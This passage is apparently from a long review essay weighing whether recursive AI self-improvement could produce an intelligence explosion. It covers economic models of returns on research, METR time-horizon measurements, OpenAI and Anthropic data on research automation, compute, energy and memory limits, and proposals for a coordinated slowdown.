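The accelerating case reaches an eightfold improvement in efficiency less than three months before the fading one. The fading case is also dangerous, since efficiency still improves a thousandfold in seven years.

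The ratio a/b is the return on research, and the loop accelerates when this ratio is above 1. Many papers write λ for a, β for b and r for the ratio. In Ord's growth equation, r is the whole exponent, 1 + a − b, but it is above 1 in the same cases. When growth is steady, the return equals the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. The return was therefore about 5 for chips and 0.2 for corn.

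Ord points out that A measures how much work the AI does, not how intelligent it is, so this model describes an explosion of AI labour. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also find ways to make itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of the return

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several estimates of the return for software: Erdil and colleagues' for chess programs, Davidson and Houlden's for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill's for both vision and language models. Tadepalli adds an estimate for the efficiency of running AI models.

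| Type of software | Estimated by | Central estimate of a/b | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above it. All five estimates are much closer to that threshold than the estimates for chips or corn, so small errors matter a great deal.

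Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that Chan and colleagues use central values of 1.40 for *a* and 1.01 for *b* in their 2026 paper on what to do about an intelligence explosion. These values give a return of about 1.39. But a value of *a* above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

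Such estimates may overstate researchers' contribution to progress, because AI laboratories' computing power grew along with their staff and allowed extra experiments.

### The 15% threshold

People still do a good part of AI research, but the simple model assumes that machines already do all of it, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces that assumption with quantities that AI companies could measure.

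They distinguish several feedback loops. Existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find new ones. In what they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. They also describe economic loops, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data.

Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.6. If existing algorithms also have a direct effect of 0.5 (1 − b, with b = 0.5), the total is 1.1. Because the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or compute.

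To apply this to real figures, Cunningham and colleagues leave out the slower economic loops and rearrange the condition:

return on research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return on research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and the supply of chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests into one number. Judging by past models, tripling the efficiency of algorithms should raise the index by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, which takes a rise of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to sustain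 the loop.

Nobody has measured the actual effect well, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas at 15% per point productivity would have risen more than ninefold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not strong enough to sustain an acceleration over this period.

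But the figure of about 9% is an average, and the effect of the next point matters more now. The same average could come from 3% per point for the first eight points and 15% per point for the last eight. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is rising, arguing that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

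The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how the threshold changes with this rate if everything else in their calculation stays the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return on research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
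| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | about 40% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The lowest figure covers only the first stage of training, in small models. The highest covers the whole process of building a model, and with that figure an effect of 9% would be above the threshold. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that an acceleration has not begun. It is more useful for showing which measurements would settle the question.

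It also separates full automation from acceleration, though people since Good have often treated them as the same. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. He could be right even if each successor took longer to build than the last. In METR's 2025 forecasting study, the median AI specialist gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

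### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The core loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI learns most easily where answers are easy to check, as in programming, mathematics and games. It could therefore keep getting better at improving its own algorithms while making slow progress at managing a company or running a hospital.

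This is a concrete version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which one ability grows explosively without improving the others. But the two kinds of capability may not stay separate for long. A system working only to raise its test scores might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, and then its broad capabilities would improve quickly too.

The wrong measure could make a narrow explosion look like a general one. METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes with a 50% success rate, could in theory become infinite. Ord explains that this would mean only that the AI had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and a rival system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

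An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and even making it infinitely efficient cuts the total only to 50. Other gains have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already gets half of the possible performance from a chip can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, so a year or two of faster progress wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun.

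### Weak links

The argument about the two processes applies to research as a whole. Research includes many different tasks, and speeding up most of them may not help much if a few stay slow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of research tasks instantly and for nothing. If no task can replace any other, human researchers can put all their time into the remaining tenth, which makes research at most ten times faster. The limit rises steeply if tasks can partly replace each other, for example if a better analysis of old experiments makes some new ones unnecessary. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when tasks can't replace each other at all. Under a formula in Tadepalli's paper, the limit would be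 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 370-fold at 0.61, the paper's main assumption. Research would approach these limits only with an enormous supply of AI labour. Still, people who agree that AI can do 90% of the work could disagree by a factor of almost 40 about how much it could speed up research.

Compute for experiments is the most obvious weak link for AI research. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its products. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a tenth as much compute for experiments.

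Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how serious this is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on what leading companies paid for researchers and compute. Their results depend on how large the experiments need to be. If researchers can learn enough from small models, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and the data suggest that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, experiments need more compute as those models grow, and the data suggest that extra researchers hardly help. Whitfill and Wu could not establish which assumption is right.

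Compute for training could be a weak link too. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in algorithms have mostly benefited very large training runs. In that case, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually have better algorithms than it could use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation, that companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for algorithms that would work well with them. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms and find them.

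### Loops that run through other industries

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from April 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues answer the argument from weak links by pointing out that the weak links can change. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the paper's model allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. If people do a tenth of the tasks this year, a hundredth next year and a thousandth the year after, the limit set by those tasks keeps rising and may never stop the acceleration.

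They also allow different industries to speed each other up. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in that industry by 0.6% and research in the other by 0.5%. Neither industry could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6% is below the 1% threshold. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is above it.

This is a good reply to the claim that a shortage of chips must end an intelligence explosion, since AI could help make more chips. But an explosion that depends on making more chips would be slower, because chip factories take years to build. It would also need investors or customers to pay for the factories, and communities to accept the data centres. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

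A small version of the economic loop already exists in AI companies. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year and helps pay for more chips. So far, though, more of the spending has come from investors expecting future returns than from revenue.

### Capability against efficiency

Tadepalli combines weak links with the idea-production model. The usual model treats all research labour as interchangeable, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and so is the idea that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace an excellent one. This casts doubt on Ord's suggestion that the labour model gives a lower bound, since copies of the same AI may contribute much less than the model assumes.

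Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An intelligence explosion based on software needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that only people can do. If capability improves without efficiency, the same number of AI workers has to cover more tasks.

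AI efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. This means that doubling the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For the acceleration to continue, each doubling must make AI at least twice as efficient.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, then uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much work remains. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people do half of all the research work now, they will do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three. Only about half of the growth in time horizons has come from better software,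 with the rest from more compute, but the return on capability is still 3.45, far above the threshold.

Since all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values:

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both returns high enough for an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability high enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency high enough | 7% |
| Neither high enough | 7% |

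Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which would lower the figure if included, and the growth of the chip supply, which would raise it. A better-supported result is that efficiency is the main obstacle, because it has the lower of the two returns in 80% of the combinations.

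Even that depends on the questionable assumption that the length of a research task determines how hard it is for AI. METR's tasks have clear goals and come mostly from software. An experienced researcher may need only an afternoon to choose which problem to work on, yet that choice could be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, people would keep doing some of the most important tasks for longer than the time horizon suggests.

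### An uncertain date

Even someone who knew the return was above 1 couldn't say when an explosion would come. Li and colleagues start with AI whose efficiency doubles about every four and a half months. If a exceeds b by 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' central estimate, the model reaches infinity after about 17 months. If a exceeds b by a tenth as much, it takes 14 years. The wait grows without limit as the difference shrinks towards zero, so if the difference might be arbitrarily small, the average wait is infinite, even for someone certain that an explosion will eventually happen.

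Li and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with a published range for the return, from about 0.7 to 2.1, which implies a 74% chance that the return is above 1. If it is, the model has a 50% chance of reaching infinity within about 17 months and a 15% chance of taking more than five years. They do not present these figures as a forecast.

In their model, capability never becomes infinite if every improvement takes at least some fixed time to reach the AI systems doing the research. This is consistent with Ord's argument that an infinite explosion needs rounds of improvement whose duration shrinks towards zero. But a delay gives only limited protection. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' estimate of the return, the number of zeros in the improvement eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, a 100-fold improvement becomes 10,000-fold after six months and 100-million-fold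 after a year.

A company could slow the loop by moving some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. In Li and colleagues' calculations, moving a fixed share of them only postpones the explosion. To turn it into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to move 47% of them by the time capability had grown tenfold and 85% by the time it had grown a thousandfold. The company would also have more reason to refuse as its AI researchers became more valuable.

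Waiting for clear evidence before acting would be risky. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and must decide whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady percentage rate. If each improvement doubles capability, an observer who accepts a 5% risk of error needs to see eight or nine of them, and by then only about a tenth of the expected time is left. If each improvement adds 10%, about a third of the time is left. Ord adds that a return measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because it may change later.

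Real observers see less than this imaginary one because they have to rely on published papers and new models. AI companies have much better information, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they use to train their models, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. In Tadepalli's analysis, knowing the efficiency of algorithms exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion can happen, almost twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together.

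## Whether AI progress itself is slowing

In November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similarly disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Many commentators concluded that scaling, the strategy of training ever larger models on ever more text, had reached its limit.

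OpenAI has since published figures that partly bear them out. They show the log-perplexity of its models, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model gives a one-in-eight chance to whichever word actually comes next, so a lower score is better. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had contributed little in between, except through the sheer size of GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 it had improved hugely. (Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is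 an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.)

The sceptics of 2024 were therefore right about pretraining at OpenAI, but any who expected AI as a whole to stall were wrong. Finding out whether progress is slowing requires measuring what the finished systems can do.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and machine-learning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

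Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. If it succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, it succeeds 67% of the time on four-hour tasks and 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than five minutes. This is why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and argues that we can't infer anything about reliable performance from the graph.

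The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

METR had earlier estimated a doubling every seven months. When the pace picked up, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had used only a small share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting answers right, so they could multiply that share quickly. Once the share was large, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as their total compute. This is a good argument, but the slowdown had not appeared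 by November 2026.

The human times are an obvious weak point because some rest on only a few attempts and METR's original method ignored failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

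The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that easier range by early 2025, so it can't explain their rapid progress since then.

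A more practical problem is that models have been getting too capable for the tests to measure well. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. In January Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and by March she thought this was much too low. Her January guess turned out to be close to the 27 hours that METR measured in November, though on different tasks.

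Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those tasks would also become too easy for AI within months.

### Work that is hard to mark

METR's tasks differ from most real work because a computer can mark them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks don't involve working with or competing against anyone else, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace skilled workers. That goes too far, since software and machine learning are the skills an intelligence explosion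 would need first, but it is a fair objection to using a time horizon to measure general intelligence.

Progress seems fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. That test covers unusual machine-learning problems, which models must solve without external tools. It has few early results, so an acceleration there might have gone undetected.

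METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new tests of AI that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, so these results show that progress on such tasks is lagging, not that it has stopped.

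### What AI does inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the most detailed figures on how AI performs in real research. It reports the share of OpenAI researchers' tasks that coding agents completed on their own. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are rough estimates made by drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates.

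| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete 50% of the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they could complete 80% of the time hardly grew. The agents got much better at long tasks that they sometimes fail but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. People who look at different success rates can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

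In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the 80% row and, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, also arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and at about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The units explain at most a factor of ten of this gap, because METR times skilled programmers who don't know the particular code, and an expert in it might need only a tenth of the time.

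How a laboratory uses the agents determines which row matters more. A researcher who can check results quickly can start several agents at once and keep whatever works. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, says that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Reliability matters much more when nobody checks the results, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at each of 20 steps completes all of them only about 1% of the time. OpenAI's figures are therefore more consistent with AI that greatly speeds up human researchers than with AI that replaces them.

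The success rates also vary by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the table understates their progress.

Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, summarized METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

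### Choosing experiments and solving problems

People have kept the work of having ideas and deciding which ones to test longer than any other part of research. OpenAI's specialists said people supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one specialist credited an agent with suggesting important ideas. Another believed people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure this would last.

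Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability in *TasteVal*. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Compute for experiments is a likely bottleneck, and a researcher who needs fewer experiments eases it. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight problems beforehand, so *TasteVal* did not test the separate skill of deciding which problem to work on.

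AI had done much worse a few months earlier in a contest that people had already worked on for two years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on one of the later records. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so people were still the better investment on budgets above a few thousand dollars. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, so the result may already be out of date.

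*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranks open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

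This figure would not be evidence of a slowdown under any plausible choice of problems. Its implications for the rate of progress are less clear, because it counts solutions from a backlog that AI suddenly became able to work through. At 32 every six months, the other 68 problems would last only about 13 months, and some are presumably much harder than those already solved. The number solved every six months will probably fall eventually, even if AI keeps improving.

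### Telling acceleration from activity

More frequent releases don't show that progress is speeding up. If models improve by 14 points a year on some index, a company can release two models, each 7 points better than the last, or seven models, each 2 points better. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but that interval alone doesn't show how much the model improved.

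The amount of code written is also a poor measure of AI progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before, despite the nearly tenfold increase in code that Clark reports. Agents make it easy to write extra tests, charts and experiments that lead nowhere. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise points out that OpenAI's activity figures don't by themselves establish that science is moving faster.

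Employees' own estimates are also unreliable. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

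METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead relies publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

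The estimate of 1.9 may be too high for AI in general. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic spent much of the period catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. OpenAI's progress looks steadier. The Russian report says that OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

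Even the meaning of "twice as fast" is open to dispute. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, since a small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, nobody can strictly prove that AI is accelerating or slowing down. But anyone who claims a slowdown needs a measure that shows it, and the time horizon, the capability index and the count of solved problems all suggest the opposite.

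### The inputs that could run out

Progress this fast uses up resources quickly, so it could still stop abruptly. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Electricity is the input with the clearest projection. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 the International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, growth of about 16% a year. That would still be only around 3% of the world's electricity, so the nearest limits are the wait for a grid connection and shortages of power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what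 the grids can support. Companies can get round the grid limits by generating power on site with gas turbines, building where grids have room, or agreeing to use less when demand peaks.

Memory and chip packaging are tighter limits in the short run. An AI processor needs stacks of fast memory, and a manufacturing step called packaging joins the two closely together. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements already take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to a December 2026 report in Android Authority. AI companies can outbid phone and computer makers for the rest, but that would only double their supply. If their needs tripled every year, they would reach that limit in less than eight months. After that they would depend on new factories, which take years to build, or on models that need less memory.

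A few years ago, data looked like the nearest limit. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there were roughly 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable public text, and expected AI companies to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. The recent improvement in pretraining suggests that a lack of data has not yet stopped progress, at least at OpenAI. Companies can also create new data by letting models attempt problems and keeping the correct answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic improvements work by getting more out of the same data. These solutions work best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of data is more likely to hold back progress in judgement than in mathematics.

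Capital has kept up so far because sales have grown even faster than spending. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the months of 2026 he covers. The five biggest spenders are on course to double their investment to over $800 billion in 2026. Two more doublings would bring it to $3.2 trillion in 2028, about a tenth of current US GDP. Investors might pay for that if revenue kept multiplying, but spending cannot keep doubling much beyond 2028. Cheaper chips would help by providing more compute for the same money.

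Local opposition is the newest obstacle and the hardest to measure. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten American states on 3 November 2026, and Political Wire reports that voters sided against the data centres in nearly every one. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers can move to other places or countries, or offer to pay for their own power supply, so these votes are more likely to delay new computing capacity than to cap it. They could hurt AI companies more if refusals spread to the few regions where the grid has spare capacity.

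### If compute grew half as fast

Older projections allowed for very fast growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) concluded that power supplies would probably allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, which implies growth of a little over threefold a year. The report projected that chip and data supplies would allow even larger runs.

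The new electricity projection implies that total AI compute will grow more slowly. The International Energy Agency attributes some 390 terawatt-hours of the increase, about three-quarters, to AI. If AI used between 15% and 40% of data centres' electricity in 2025, its consumption would grow by 25% to 44% a year. Chips have been doing about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year. If that continues, total AI compute would grow between 1.7-fold and 2-fold a year, whereas the supply of chips has recently tripled each year. A company could still enlarge its biggest training runs faster than this for a while by giving them a larger share of its compute.

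Growth of 1.7-fold a year is about half the current pace, because two years of it produce about the same gain as one year of tripling. Its effect on progress can be estimated from figures that Cunningham and colleagues use. They define the efficiency of algorithms by how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, so tripling compute should help as much as tripling efficiency, which adds about 7 points to the Epoch index. Compute and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so together they should add about 14 points a year, which is the pace that Epoch AI measured.

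If growth in compute alone slowed, the total would fall to 10.5 points a year. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that growth in time horizons slows in proportion to growth in the index. The last column gives the time needed for time horizons to grow from the current 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of human work.

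| Compute growth | Progress in algorithms | Index points a year | Time horizon doubles every | From 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 14 | 3.6 months | 1.9 years |
| Halved | Unchanged | 10.5 | 4.8 months | 2.5 years |
| Halved | A quarter slower | 8.75 | 5.8 months | 3.0 years |
| Halved | Half as fast | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.7 years |

Even in the last row, AI would improve about as fast as METR believed it was improving in early 2025. Halving the growth of compute would delay such systems by seven months to two years. The calculation ignores the possibility that AI researchers make up for some of the lost compute, which would shorten the delay. It also assumes that the present trend would otherwise continue, but Fithian's results suggest that the next tenfold increase in task length may be harder than the last.

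### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies could also slow AI development before any resource runs out. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI researchers signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways of doing this. They were asking for less than an immediate pause, since governments would decide later whether to act. Anthropic has also stated that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

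On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed with it. Six days later, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law to allow talks about safety.

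The agreements that followed mostly concern how companies check their systems. Reuters reports that six companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but, according to The Next Web, set no deadlines or common limits on risk. While Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate. Competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage, which is the main reason to involve governments.

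An agreed slowdown would also need a measurable limit. A cap on training compute is relatively easy to check because it limits something physical, but models would still improve through better algorithms. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, the best model allowed under a fixed cap would gain about 7 points a year, half the current pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure instead, which would capture gains from better pretraining algorithms as well as from larger models. But perplexity depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and on its training data, so it is hard to compare between companies. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, so a limit based on it would have registered almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

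## Whether AI can become dangerous without a singularity

Even if one of the three objections to a singularity succeeded completely, it would not show that AI is safe. AI could still do harm while improving at an ordinary pace, and experts disagree about how great that harm could be.

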